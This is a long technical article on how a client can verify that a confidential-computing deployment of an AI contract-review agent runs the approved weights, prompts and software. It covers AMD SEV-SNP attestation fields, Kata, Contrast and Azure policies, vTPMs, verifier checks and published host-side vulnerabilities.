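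Setting up dm-verity requires administrator rights over the guest's kernel, which ordinary containers don't have. The operator can add this step to the guest image, but then has to maintain an image with its own launch digest. Alternatively, it can grant the model server's container extra rights, which the launcher gives up before it starts the server. The operator can then keep the standard guest image, because the launcher is part of the container image, the agent policy pins that image's digest, and HOST_DATA covers the policy. The firm's auditor has to review the launcher too.

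The launcher should be the first program in the model server's container, so that the host can't start the server without it. Edgeless Systems warns that the host can start containers in any order or omit some of them. If the launcher had its own container, the host could leave that container out and start the model server unchecked.

The host can also omit environment variables that the policy specifies. This could recreate the weakness behind the attack on NEAR AI, whose model server had no password on its administrative routes. Suppose the contract agent's server reads its administrator password from a variable and requires no password if that variable is missing. Even if the operator has set the password correctly, the host can drop the variable, and the policy won't block this. The launcher should refuse to start the server unless every required variable is present.

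The system prompt must be stored where the host can't read it. Init-data is unsuitable because anyone with permission to read pod descriptions can decode the base64 annotation. A prompt in an environment variable would end up in init-data too, since the generated policy contains the permitted values. Edgeless Systems mentions this leak for variables that operators fill from Kubernetes secrets. The operator can instead store the prompt and its salt in Trustee, which releases them only to a guest with approved init-data. But whoever runs Trustee can replace the prompt there without changing HOST_DATA. The launcher should therefore compare the prompt it receives with the salted hash in the manifest. Otherwise, the firm has only the operator's word that the prompt hasn't changed.

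### Contrast: a verifier inside the deployment

Contrast uses a program called the initdata-processor to check the init-data document before the Kata agent starts. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* describes how the program finds the document on a special virtual disk, computes its SHA-256 hash and stops the guest if the hash differs from HOST_DATA. Older versions of Contrast put only the policy's hash in HOST_DATA. Version 1.26 uses the hash of the whole init-data document, which contains the policy.

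Contrast also has a deployment manifest, a JSON file with the expected launch digests, the hashes of all permitted init-data documents and the keys that may authorise later updates. It doesn't cover weights or prompts, so it doesn't replace the contract agent's manifest. The operator gives the deployment manifest to the Coordinator, a confidential pod that verifies the others. The Coordinator compares each pod's launch digest and HOST_DATA with the deployment manifest and issues a certificate to the pods that match.

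The law firm can therefore verify the Coordinator once and then accept connections from any pod with one of its certificates, without reading each pod's report. This is convenient for a service with dozens of pods that Kubernetes keeps replacing. But the firm has to know which deployment manifest the Coordinator is enforcing, and whether the firm approves of every init-data document on the list. It also relies on Contrast's command-line tool, which contains the reference values for the Coordinator, so a doctored copy of the tool could make the firm accept a doctored Coordinator. The operator also depends on the tool to generate the policies, and Edgeless Systems advises running it only on a computer that the workload's owner trusts.

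Contrast also uses the ID block to enforce the launch digest and guest policy. The block needs a signature, but Edgeless Systems, which ships the block with the software, didn't want customers to have to trust a signing key it held. The company's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains its solution, a signature for which nobody holds the private key.

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. Normally the signer computes them from the message and a private key. Contrast works backwards: it fixes the signature at *r* = 2 and *s* = 1 and calculates a public key *Q* under which that signature is valid for this ID block:

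*Q* = *r*⁻¹(*sR* − *zG*) = 2⁻¹(*R* − *zG*)

Here *z* is the hash of the ID block, *G* is the elliptic curve's standard starting point, and *R* is a point whose first coordinate is *r*. Two points have that coordinate, so there are two possible keys, and Contrast always takes the smaller. Finding the matching private key would mean solving the problem that ECDSA's security depends on, so nobody can sign a different ID block under the same public key.

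Changing the launch digest or the guest policy changes *z*, and therefore *Q*. The hash of *Q* appears in the attestation report, where it identifies the ID block instead of a signer. *Q* also goes into every key that the guest derives from the secure processor, so an altered guest image gets different sealing keys even if the guest doesn't request the launch digest as an input. But this also means the operator can't carry sealed data over to a new image by signing both images with the same key. The initdata-processor and the Coordinator still have to check the init-data.

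### Azure: the hash of a policy

Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service that runs containers without a Kubernetes cluster, uses no init-data. Its confidential containers run on Parma, the design in which an execution policy limits what the host can make the guest do. According to Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances*, the host supplies the SHA-256 digest of this policy when the machine boots, and the value stays in the HostData field for the machine's lifetime. (Johnson and colleagues mention SHA-512 as an example of a hash function for this step, but a SHA-512 hash is twice as long as the field.)

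Like init-data, the policy is passed as base64 text, and its hash covers the decoded bytes. Microsoft's documentation for CCF, a framework for confidential services, confirms this. An auditor who hashes the base64 text gets a value that doesn't match.

The guest's side of the check is in hcsshim, Microsoft's open-source code for starting containers in virtual machines. A 2022 change, *Add guest package for fetching attestation report via syscall*, made the guest compute the digest of the policy it receives, fetch its own attestation report and compare the two. During the review, one developer was alarmed by the number of conversions between base64, raw bytes and hexadecimal text. Another replied that the code should handle these values as typed blocks of the right size, so that nobody could compare them in the wrong format.

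Azure also handles container images differently from Contrast, where the guest downloads the image and checks its digest. In Azure, the host downloads the image, and the guest checks the dm-verity root hash of each layer against the policy. The layers must also be in a listed order, because files in a higher layer hide files of the same name in lower ones. The policy can also record earlier events. For example, it can store where a disk is mounted and then block the host from mounting another disk in the same place. *securitypolicy* (2024), a tool for Microsoft's own developers, generates such policies, which can take a long time because it processes every layer of every container.

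With this arrangement, the operator can commit to weights simply by packing them into an image layer. The policy then contains the layer's root hash, and the kernel checks every read, so no launcher is needed. The operator should find out whether the cloud service accepts a 140 GB layer before designing around it.

Johnson and colleagues used a different method when they tested the design with NVIDIA's Triton, a model server. They kept the model on an encrypted remote disk. A helper container obtained the key by attestation and mounted the disk, and the unmodified server read the model from it. Here too, enforcing the policy reduced performance by only about 1%. Encryption alone doesn't identify the model, so the law firm would still need a root hash.

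Azure's attestation service identifies the guest image by issuing a token with the launch digest, the policy hash, a debugging flag and a statement that the image complies with Azure's requirements. Microsoft also signs a document that endorses the image's digest. A firm that accepts this endorsement relies on Microsoft to decide which guest images are good, even though Microsoft is also the host. The firm can reduce this dependence by getting the raw attestation report from Microsoft's open-source helper container and comparing the digest with one that its own auditor has approved.

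Microsoft also offered a preview of Kata-based confidential containers on its Kubernetes service. It scheduled the preview to end in March 2026 and named Container Instances, Red Hat OpenShift and the open-source Confidential Containers among the alternatives. Much of the published advice on "confidential containers on Azure" is about that preview, so an operator should check which product a guide describes.

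| | Confidential Containers | Contrast 1.26 | Azure Container Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| What HOST_DATA covers | The init-data document | The init-data document | The decoded execution policy |
| Hash function | SHA-256, or the start of SHA-384 or SHA-512 | SHA-256 | SHA-256 |
| What checks it in the guest | Attestation Agent | initdata-processor | Microsoft's guest agent |
| Who approves the value | The owner of the secret, through Trustee's resource policy | The workload owner, through the deployment manifest | The user or key service that checks the report |
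| How the guest image is identified | Reference values in Trustee | Deployment manifest and ID block | Microsoft's endorsement or the verifier's own value |

### Mistakes that block a pod, and flaws that let the host in

Most configuration mistakes are harmless to the client because they stop the service. Red Hat's guide for bare-metal servers, which run without a cloud provider's hypervisor, mixed SHA-384 and SHA-256 in its instructions for Trustee's reference values. A pod can still start normally, because the runtime and the guest both use the algorithm named in the init-data document. Trustee then compares the hash with a reference value computed with a different function, and the check fails. The engineer who reported the error recommended checking which algorithm the document names before choosing a hashing tool. The guide also discussed vTPM registers, which bare-metal servers don't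 have.

Other mistakes can also keep a pod from starting. In one version of Red Hat's software, a pod whose init-data contained no agent policy didn't get the default policy either, and failed to start. A sample policy in Red Hat's documentation lacked three import lines that Rego needed, so pods that used it stayed in the "creating" state. The sample policy from Confidential Containers also omits these lines, so an operator may have to add them.

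A permissive policy is more dangerous because everything appears to work. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns against using the default Kata agent policy in production and requires operators to block at least ExecProcessRequest, the request behind `kubectl exec`. The base policy in Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* also blocks ReadStreamRequest, which lets the host read a container's output, and SetPolicyRequest, which concerns changes to the policy. If the contract agent's server ever writes part of a prompt or a contract to its log, blocking ReadStreamRequest is as necessary as blocking ExecProcessRequest.

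The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-58354 Detail* (September 2025) describes a flaw in Kata Containers up to version 3.20.0 that let a malicious host get around a correct policy on Intel TDX systems. The host could make selected disk operations fail, and the guest then skipped the init-data check instead of stopping. This let the host run any workload while Trustee accepted it as a harmless one. The hash in the hardware field was correct, but the guest never compared it with the init-data document. Version 3.21.0 fixed the flaw. Operators who write their own launcher should also test this case, by removing the manifest and by making reads fail halfway through.

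The second flaw was a weak policy rule for CopyFile, the request that the Kata runtime uses to copy files into a guest. NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) describes how a host could write to arbitrary locations in the workload's image, replace programs there and extract data from the containers. The flaw affected Kata versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0. Contrast had the same problem, and its advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks*, calls the result a full takeover of the guest. In this case the guest did check the document, the hash matched, and the Kata agent enforced the policy as written.

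Kata 3.29.0 and Contrast 1.19.1 contain the fix, but installing it doesn't change existing policies. A Contrast operator has to generate new ones, which gives every pod a new init-data hash, and remove the old hashes from the deployment manifest and any key broker's rules. Otherwise the host can start a guest with the old init-data document, and the verifier will accept the faulty policy in it because the old hash is still allowed.

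## What can change after launch without showing in the report?

The CopyFile flaw let a host replace programs in a guest that had already passed every check. A report requested after such an attack would contain the same launch digest and HOST_DATA as one requested before it, because both fields describe the launch. A guest may run for months after launch, and the law firm sends its contracts during that time, so it needs to know which changes don't show up in the two fields and what else could prevent or reveal them.

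### No command or message extends a measurement

The secure processor tracks whether a guest is launching or running. SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE, which adds pages to the launch digest, and SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH, which sets HOST_DATA, work only during the launch. The host gets the error INVALID_GUEST_STATE if it sends SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE for a running guest. The commands that AMD lists for a running guest assign it to processor cores, manage its memory pages, shut it down or pass on its messages, and none of them adds to a measurement.

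The guest can't add one either. It communicates with the secure processor through encrypted messages, and revision 1.57 of AMD's specification defines nine kinds of request. Four are for an attestation report, a derived key, a check of processor features and clock information. The other five deal with migration. A Linux header file that Google hosts also has no message for extending a measurement.

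Revision 1.57 dates from January 2025, and AMD has since published revision 1.58. One new command, SNP_VERIFY_MITIGATION, lets the host query and start the firmware's fixes for particular vulnerabilities, according to the Linux kernel mailing list's *crypto/ccp*. A separate specification for trusted devices, last revised in July 2025, adds four guest messages, all about devices. The new security features of AMD's newest server processors, the EPYC 9006 series (code-named Venice), include post-quantum cryptography and protection against some physical attacks. Neither AMD's feature list nor StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) mentions a runtime measurement register.

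Feature lists leave some features out, so an operator with newer firmware should also query the firmware with the FEATURE_INFO command. The command returns one bit for each kind of guest request the firmware supports. Revision 1.57 defines nine of these bits and reserves the rest. A register that guests could extend would need a new kind of request, which would probably get its own bit.

Intel TDX has registers of this kind. Software can change one only by submitting an event, which the TDX module combines with the old value: new = H(old ‖ event). If the contract agent recorded the hash of its lease adapter and later that of a second adapter, the final value would depend on both hashes and their order, and no later event could restore the earlier value. Sathyanarayanan and Xing (2025) describe four of these registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], alongside one that covers the guest's initial state.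 The Linux kernel mailing list's *virt* (2025) specifies that a program on Linux extends a register by writing exactly 48 bytes to a file. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* assigns the first three to the firmware's configuration, the boot loader and the kernel, and leaves the fourth to the customer's software. Ortiz (2024), in *tsm*, also lists Arm's and RISC-V's confidential-computing designs as having runtime registers, but doesn't list AMD's.

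### A week in the life of the contract agent

Suppose the contract agent starts on Monday with every file matching the manifest. The table lists events that might happen by Friday. None of them changes MEASUREMENT or HOST_DATA while the guest is running. The last column shows whether the manifest's hash would differ after a relaunch if the operator updated the manifest honestly. That hash affects MEASUREMENT or appears in HOST_DATA, depending on the operator's design.

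| Event in the running guest | What measured code can do | Manifest hash after a relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| The host swaps the weights on the disk | Refuse: dm-verity returns a read error | Different |
| The operator loads other weights into the running server | Refuse: close the server's route for updating weights | Different |
| The operator adds an adapter | Refuse: load only adapters in the manifest | Different |
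| The operator edits the system prompt | Refuse: use only the copy the launcher checked | Different |
| A tool server supplies a new tool list | Refuse: compare the list with its hash | Different |
| The agent downloads a software package | Refuse: block downloads, or accept only listed hashes | Different if the manifest or server image now includes the package |
| An administrator opens a shell | Refuse the login, but not foresee the commands | The same |
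| An attacker takes over the server process | Limit the damage | The same |

The two rows about weights differ because dm-verity checks only what the guest reads from the protected disk. Once the weights are in GPU memory, a model server may be able to replace them. SGLang, the server that NEAR AI used, has an administrative route for this. If the operator used it to load a cheaper model, the genuine weights would still be on the disk, but the firm's requests would go to the cheaper model. Either the launcher has to start the server with such routes closed, or a measured proxy in front of the server has to block them.

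Adapters need the same care, because some model servers can load one on request without a restart. In vLLM, a widely used open-source server, the operator must set an environment variable to allow this. A launcher that passes on only the variables in the manifest can therefore keep it off. If the operator needs several adapters, the manifest can list them all, and the server can switch between them while staying within what the firm approved.

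A manifest could also contain the operator's public key and allow any adapter signed with that key. The guest would still enforce the rule, but the firm would be approving adapters that don't exist yet, and would again rely on the operator's choices. This approach can make sense if the key belongs to an auditor instead.

Editing the system prompt file after launch has no effect if the agent program reads the prompt only once, from the copy the launcher checked, but it does if the program reopens the original file for each request. The launcher's check is genuine in both cases, so an auditor has to read the agent program as well as the launcher.

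An agent's tool list can change without any action by the operator. Agents often get their tool definitions from the server that runs the tools. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, includes a notification that the list has changed. The contract agent should compare the hash of each new list with the one in its manifest and keep the old list if they differ.

Packages are harder to handle because downloading them may be part of the agent's work. For example, an agent that can run Python programs might receive a scanned lease, install a text-recognition package from the internet and run it on the lease. The manifest identifies the Python interpreter but not the downloaded code. The operator can put the common packages in the server image and block the rest, though some tasks will then fail. It can also allow downloads only in a separate guest that never receives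 client documents.

### What measured code can't foresee

The launcher can refuse an unlisted adapter because it can recognise a request to load one and check that request against the manifest. But an exploit arrives in a request that the server is supposed to accept.

For example, an attacker might send the agent a contract as a malformed PDF. A bug in the PDF reader lets the file overwrite part of the agent's memory, and the attacker's code runs inside the agent. No new file appears on the disk and no new program starts. The code can then send other clients' contracts to the attacker through any connection the agent is allowed to open. Asad and colleagues point out that such bugs are as exploitable in an SEV-SNP guest as on any other Linux system, because memory encryption protects the program from the host but not from the input it reads.

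The operator can still limit what the attacker gains. It can run the PDF reader in a separate process without network access, restrict outgoing connections to a short list of addresses, and deny these processes access to the device that requests attestation reports. Without access to that device, the attacker can't directly obtain a fresh report containing a key of their own in REPORT_DATA. These precautions are part of the measured image or the manifest, so an auditor can check them before the firm sends anything. A relaunch also removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but another malformed PDF can exploit the same bug.

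Measured code can refuse an administrator's shell login. The operator can build the image without remote login, and the agent policy can block Kubernetes' `kubectl exec`. But if the image allows a login for emergencies, an auditor can't review in advance the commands an administrator will type. An administrator with full rights could stop the launcher's checks, mount another disk and restart the model server with different weights. The firm should therefore treat such an image as one that lets the operator change anything.

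The host can also intervene after launch, and other fields of the report give some warning of this. If the guest policy allows debugging, the host can write to the guest's memory with the SNP_DBG_ENCRYPT command. The firm can see from the policy field that the host can do this, but not whether it has. The host can also replace the secure processor's firmware while guests are running. The report has separate fields for the firmware version at launch and the current version, so the firm can notice such an update even though MEASUREMENT and HOST_DATA stay the same.

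### Load order, load time and individual requests

Even if nobody breaks the rules, the two fields leave out much of what the guest did. If the manifest lists a lease adapter and an employment adapter, its hash is the same whichever one the server loads first, even if the server never loads the other. The firm can't learn from the report which adapter was active when the agent read a particular contract.

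The fields also contain no times. A random number in REPORT_DATA shows that the report is fresh, but the guest may have been running for five minutes or five months. The report ID, a random value that the secure processor generates at the start of each launch, helps a little. If the ID changes from one day to the next, the firm is connected to a guest from a different launch, but the operator could have started that guest long ago and kept it in reserve.

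The attestation report doesn't show the text of individual requests either. The manifest fixes the system prompt, but the model also reads today's date, passages from the clause library and the user's question. A dishonest agent program could add an instruction for one client only, such as to treat a certain insurer leniently, without changing the report. An auditor could find this if the program's code contains the instruction or a way to receive it.

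The agent program can produce the missing record by signing a receipt for each answer. The receipt would contain the time, the name of the active adapter, and hashes of the complete prompt and the answer. If REPORT_DATA ties the signing key to the guest, the firm can connect the receipt to the measured launch. The receipt is only as reliable as the program that writes it, so an attacker who controls that program can sign false ones. The accuracy of the time also depends on where the guest gets it.

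### Relaunching with a new manifest

The simplest way to handle legitimate changes is to forbid them in the running guest. When the operator wants a new prompt or adapter, it publishes a new manifest, starts a new guest and stops the old one. The launch fields then cover the change, and the firm can refuse to connect until it has approved the new hash.

A relaunch takes a while because the model server has to load the weights again, even if the operator changed only one word of the prompt. StorageReview describes a test in which AMD streamed model weights from ordinary memory to a GPU at 89% to 95% of a PCIe 5 connection's limit of about 63 GB/s. At that rate, the contract agent's 140 GB model would reach the GPU in about two and a half seconds. Encrypting the traffic between a confidential guest and its GPU can make this much slower. But the weights also have to be read from a disk, which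 usually delivers far less than 63 GB/s, so reading them may take longer than the transfer.

For a rough estimate, assume that the guest reads and verifies 2 GB/s, about what one processor core can hash. Assume also that shutting down the old guest, booting the new one and preparing the server take two minutes in total. The table compares the contract agent's model with a 554 GB model, the larger of the two that Tinfoil timed when preparing disk images. The last two columns show how much of a server's working time the relaunches take.

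| Model | Reading the weights | Whole relaunch | Lost with one relaunch a day | Lost with one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GB | 1 min 10 s | 3 min 10 s | 0.2% | 5% |
| 554 GB | 4 min 37 s | 6 min 37 s | 0.5% | 11% |

Loading time depends heavily on storage speed. At 0.5 GB/s, which is plausible for a network disk, reading the larger model alone would take more than 18 minutes. On a fast disk, the dm-verity checks also add to the reading time. An operator can reload the model less often by combining several prompt changes into one release.

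With a single server, the agent is unavailable during the relaunch unless the operator has spare GPUs for the new guest. With 20 servers, the operator can replace one guest at a time. At 3 minutes and 10 seconds each, this takes a little over an hour, during which 19 servers are always available. The old and new manifests are both in use during that hour, so the firm has to accept both hashes or make sure its requests reach only guests with the hash it approved. Each relaunch also erases what the old guest kept in memory, such as the model's intermediate results for a long contract, and the new guest has to compute it again.

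An operator that edits prompts many times a day can split the service into two guests. A small one without a GPU holds the agent program, the prompt and the tool definitions, and a large one holds the model server and the weights. The small guest's manifest lists the large guest's launch digest and manifest hash, and the agent program checks the large guest's report before sending it any text. After a prompt change, the operator relaunches only the small guest, which has no weights to load. The firm can verify only the small guest, provided its auditor has examined how the agent program checks the large one. For the contract agent, this is probably better than allowing prompt edits in a running guest.

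### A vTPM at the highest privilege level

Services that can't list every change in advance, for instance because their agents have to install packages, can record changes in a vTPM. Like a hardware TPM chip, a vTPM has registers that software can extend in the same way as Intel's, and it signs their values on request in a statement called a quote. The guest sends the quote with an event log, which lists what went into each register. A verifier recomputes the register values from the log and compares them with the quote.

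A vTPM inside the guest is useful only if the rest of the guest can't tamper with it. If it ran as an ordinary program under Linux, an attacker with full rights could overwrite its registers or steal its signing key. SEV-SNP's four privilege levels, called VMPLs, can prevent this. A small program called a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) hosts the vTPM at level 0, the most privileged, and Linux runs at a less privileged level. The processor then stops Linux from reading or changing the SVSM's memory, even if an attacker controls the Linux kernel. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) defines how Linux and the SVSM communicate.

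The firm also needs evidence that the key signing the quotes belongs to this vTPM. The SVSM provides it by tying the vTPM's key to a hardware report:

1. The hypervisor loads the SVSM as part of the launch, so the launch digest covers it.
2. The SVSM starts at level 0 and creates the vTPM, including a key pair called the endorsement key.
3. The firm sends a random number, and Linux asks the SVSM for evidence about the vTPM.
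4. The SVSM requests an attestation report at level 0. In REPORT_DATA it puts a hash of the random number and a short description of the vTPM, which includes the public endorsement key.
5. The firm checks the signature, the launch digest, the privilege level in the report and the hash in REPORT_DATA.
6. The vTPM uses the endorsement key to show that a second key, which signs the quotes, is in the same vTPM. The firm can then verify quotes with that second key.

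The privilege level is essential in step 5 because Linux can also request reports and choose their REPORT_DATA. An attacker who controlled Linux could invent a vTPM and put the hash of its key in a genuine report. However, each level has its own key for messages to the secure processor, and the SVSM does not share the level-0 key with Linux. The attacker's report would therefore have a less privileged level, and the firm would reject it.

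This arrangement requires the firm to trust more code. The SVSM can read all of the guest's memory, including the contracts, so a bug in it or in its vTPM could expose them. AMD defines only the interface and encourages several implementations, so an auditor has to review the particular SVSM measured in the launch digest. The March 2026 revision adds optional services for emulating an interrupt controller and for a protected part of the boot firmware. An operator that only wants a vTPM can keep the SVSM smaller by leaving these out.

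### What the vTPM's registers record

The vTPM's registers contain only what other software submits, so the contract agent's operator has to decide which program records each event. The firmware and boot loader normally record the next piece of software before they start it. After that, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files when programs open or run them. Google Cloud lists register 10 for IMA.

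IMA can record the text-recognition package that the contract agent downloaded, but only if its rules cover the package's files. Python reads most packages as ordinary text files, so a rule that covers only programs and shared libraries would miss them. The agent program itself could submit the hash of a new adapter or an edited prompt before using the file. The registers would then also show the order of these changes.

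When an administrator opens a shell, IMA can record that the shell program ran, but not the commands typed into it. The malformed PDF attack may leave no trace in the registers, because the attacker's code never existed as a separate file. If the attacker later starts a program from the disk, IMA may record it. An attacker with full rights over Linux can't remove that entry from the register, but can stop IMA from recording anything further.

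Checking these records also takes more work than comparing one digest. Programs can open files in a different order on each boot, which changes the final register value even if all the files are the same. The firm's verifier therefore has to compare each entry in the event log with a list of acceptable files. It also needs a new quote from time to time. If it requests one every hour, the agent could use an unapproved package for almost an hour before the firm noticed. A launcher that blocks the package prevents this, so the vTPM is best reserved for changes that the operator can't forbid.

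### Who runs the vTPM?

*Remote attestation of confidential VMs using ephemeral vTPMs* (Narayanan et al., 2023) describes a vTPM of this kind. The prototype ran it in an SVSM at level 0 and used Keylime, an open-source attestation system, to verify the guest. The vTPM was ephemeral, meaning it kept no state across restarts and created new keys at each launch. A host therefore had no stored vTPM state to copy or replace with an older version. But a guest can't keep a disk key in the vTPM across restarts, so the operator needs another place for it, such as a key broker.

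COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source project that SUSE started in the same year, is developing a general-purpose SVSM. The SVSM is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and includes a vTPM. Linux has had a driver for SVSM-based vTPMs since version 6.16, released in 2025. An operator that controls the hypervisor can therefore build the arrangement from open-source parts. On a public cloud, doing so depends on whether the provider lets customers load their own SVSM, just as the launch digest's usefulness depends on custom firmware.

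Cloud providers also offer their own vTPMs. Google Cloud's vTPM records the later boot stages, which the launch digest doesn't cover, but Google describes these measurements as "software-attested instead of hardware". In Confidential Space, Google's service for running containers on protected data, the vTPM's register 13 holds measurements of the workload and its configuration. The law firm could use them to check whether the contract agent's operator had started a different container, but it would have to trust Google to run the vTPM honestly.

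Azure's confidential virtual machines run the vTPM inside the guest's protected memory, at a higher privilege level than the customer's operating system, and a hardware report ties the vTPM's key to the guest. This protects the registers from an intruder in Linux and from an administrator on the host. But Microsoft supplies the software at that higher level, and that software can read the contracts. The firm needs a way to identify and inspect the software, or it has to trust Microsoft's account of what the software does.

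## How does a verifier check the commitment, and what can defeat it?

The law firm doesn't trust the owner of the machine that supplies the evidence, so it runs a verifier on its own computers. The verifier sends the contract agent a random number, and the guest returns an attestation report, the manifest and the certificates for the signing key. The verifier then makes the following checks and closes the connection if any fails.

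| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead from the signing key to AMD's root key | A report from software that imitates an AMD processor |
| The signature is valid for this report | A report that somebody altered on the way |
| The firmware versions and mitigation fields meet the firm's minimum | A platform with flaws that AMD has already fixed |
| The guest policy forbids debugging | A host with permission to read and write the guest's memory |
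| The privilege level (VMPL) is the expected one | A report that less privileged software in the guest requested |
| MEASUREMENT equals the expected launch digest | A guest with different firmware, kernel or launcher |
| HOST_DATA equals the hash of the manifest the firm approved | A guest launched for another manifest |
| The manifest's entries match published files | Hashes that belong to other weights or software than the names beside them |
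| The hash in REPORT_DATA covers the firm's random number | An old report |
| The same hash covers the public key of this connection | A genuine report from a machine at the end of some other connection |

The verifier can't rely on any field until it has checked the certificates and the signature. It needs its own copy of AMD's root key to check them, because a host could send a complete and consistent chain that ends at the host's own key. It should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates. Comparing the manifest with published files takes much longer than the other checks, since somebody has to download the model and compute its root hash. An auditor can do this once for each manifest.

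The report contains several sets of firmware versions, including the current, committed and launch versions. A host can roll the firmware back to the committed version but no further, so the verifier should compare the committed version with the minimum it accepts. It should also check the launch version, because a firmware update doesn't repair a guest that the host tampered with under the old firmware.

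If the host requests a report itself, using AMD's SNP_HV_REPORT_REQ command, the report fails the last two checks because its REPORT_DATA is all zeros. An auditor could still use such reports to list what a provider has launched.

### A report with one wrong number

Suppose the contract agent runs on a server from AMD's EPYC 9004 series and the operator has put the manifest's hash in HOST_DATA. The firm's verifier receives these (invented) values:

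| Check | Expected | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | End at AMD's root key | End at AMD's root key | Pass |
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Pass |
| Secure processor firmware | 0x1C or higher | 0x1B | **Fail** |
| Debugging | Forbidden | Forbidden | Pass |
| VMPL | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| MEASUREMENT | d29e… | d29e… | Pass |
| HOST_DATA | 6b1f… | 6b1f… | Pass |
| Root hash of the published weights | 7be0… | 7be0… | Pass |
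| Hash of random number and connection key | 77c0… | 77c0… | Pass |

The firm still has to refuse, even though both launch fields match, because the version is 0x1B. Version 0x1C is the lowest on this series with AMD's fix for Fabricked, an attack that lets a host forge reports. With 0x1B, the host may have put the expected digest and HOST_DATA in the report of a different guest.

A careless verifier could miss this failure. The report packs the versions of several components into one 64-bit number, and on this series the microcode version comes first and the secure processor's firmware second:

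```
Minimum:  0x541C00000000000A   (microcode 0x54, firmware 0x1C)
Report:   0x551B00000000000A   (microcode 0x55, firmware 0x1B)
```

If the two values are compared as single numbers, the report's value is higher than the minimum, because its newer microcode outweighs the older firmware. The verifier has to unpack the number and compare each component separately. AMD arranges the components differently on its newer "Turin" processors, so the verifier also needs to know the processor generation.

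### Where the expected values come from

AMD supplies the root key and publishes many of the minimum versions in its security bulletins. The firm generates the random number itself and sees the connection's public key. The obvious source for the launch digest and the manifest hash is the operator, whose honesty the firm is trying to check.

Reproducible builds and a public log like Tinfoil's reduce this dependence, but only if an auditor uses them. A signed release shows who published a value. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, however, so the verifier also needs a list of withdrawn versions.

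The auditor then needs a format for sending the values to the firm's verifier. CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is a proposed standard for this, and *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) adapts it to AMD's fields. In this profile, entry 0 can hold the launch digest and the policy flags, entry 2 the privilege level and entry 7 the reported firmware version. HOST_DATA is in entry 8, next to flags that describe the server. REPORT_DATA has no reference value, because it differs for every connection.

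A verifier may leave HOST_DATA out of its converted copy of the report if the field is all zeros, so if the firm expects a manifest hash, its software must treat a missing value as a mismatch. The profile stores a minimum firmware version as one 64-bit number, which makes the comparison error described above easy to make. Glaze doesn't intend the format for complex decisions, so a rule such as "this manifest only with these guest images" belongs in the verifier's own policy. The 2024 draft expired in April 2025 and still had a placeholder for the profile's permanent identifier.

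None of this helps much if nobody has examined the software behind the digest, and independent examinations are scarce. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind the private inference services he reviewed, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. NEAR AI and Phala use dstack for their services, and the reseller Venice relies on it through them for its encrypted service. Miller also found no bug bounty program that covers any of these services.

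### A key that requires both fields

A human at the law firm might overlook a failed check. A key broker can enforce the checks automatically, by withholding the key to the lease adapter unless they all succeed. The operator could give it this rule:

```
Release the lease adapter's key only if:
  the certificates and signature are valid
  the firmware meets the minimum for this processor series
  debugging is forbidden and the VMPL is 0
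  MEASUREMENT and HOST_DATA are one of these pairs:
      d29e…  with  6b1f…     (16 virtual processors)
      84b7…  with  6b1f…     (32 virtual processors)
  REPORT_DATA is the hash of the broker's random number
      and the guest's public key
Then encrypt the adapter's key to that public key.
```

The broker needs both launch fields for the same reasons as the firm. Listing them in pairs excludes unsafe combinations of image and manifest. The last line keeps the host, which relays the reply, from reading the key on its way to the guest.

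This rule works for the contract agent because the agent has a guest to itself. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a harder case, in which the company's version of Kubernetes puts all the pods on a server into one confidential virtual machine. The pods have the same launch measurements even when they run different containers, so a broker that relied on those measurements would give any pod the secrets of every other. HOST_DATA wouldn't distinguish them either, because the machine has only one HOST_DATA value. The company therefore had to establish each pod's identity inside the machine after launch. A pod with a different image or different arguments can get the encrypted weights but not the key.

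In that design the broker runs in a confidential virtual machine. The owner of the weights should check the broker's report before depositing a key, or the broker's operator could read the key.

### Forged reports and exposed memory

All of these checks assume that the secure processor reports accurate values and that the host can't access the guest's memory. Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 break one or both assumptions. Attacks differ in what they compromise. An attack on the commitment makes the guest run something other than what its hashes identify. An attack on the signature gets false values signed with AMD's key. An attack on the link sends the firm's contracts to a different machine from the one the firm checked.

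*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack that breaks both the signature and the commitment. A host that controls the hypervisor and the server's BIOS can forge attestation reports, so it could run a cheaper model and show the firm the approved model's launch digest and HOST_DATA. It can also switch on debugging in a genuine guest and then read and change its memory, and no mechanism in SEV-SNP detects this. The attack requires no physical access to the server, and it falls within AMD's threat model, which treats both the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted.

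The researchers informed AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixes for its main server processors that November and December, about four months before it published AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026). The bulletin's summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but its table lists fixes for three generations of EPYC processors. A verifier can recognise a patched server by the firmware version in the report:

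| EPYC series | Generation | Lowest version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 | Zen 3 | 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 0x1C |
| 9005 | Zen 5 | 0x5 |

AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. A firm that acted only on high scores would not have raised its minimum version, even though forged reports defeat the purpose of attestation.

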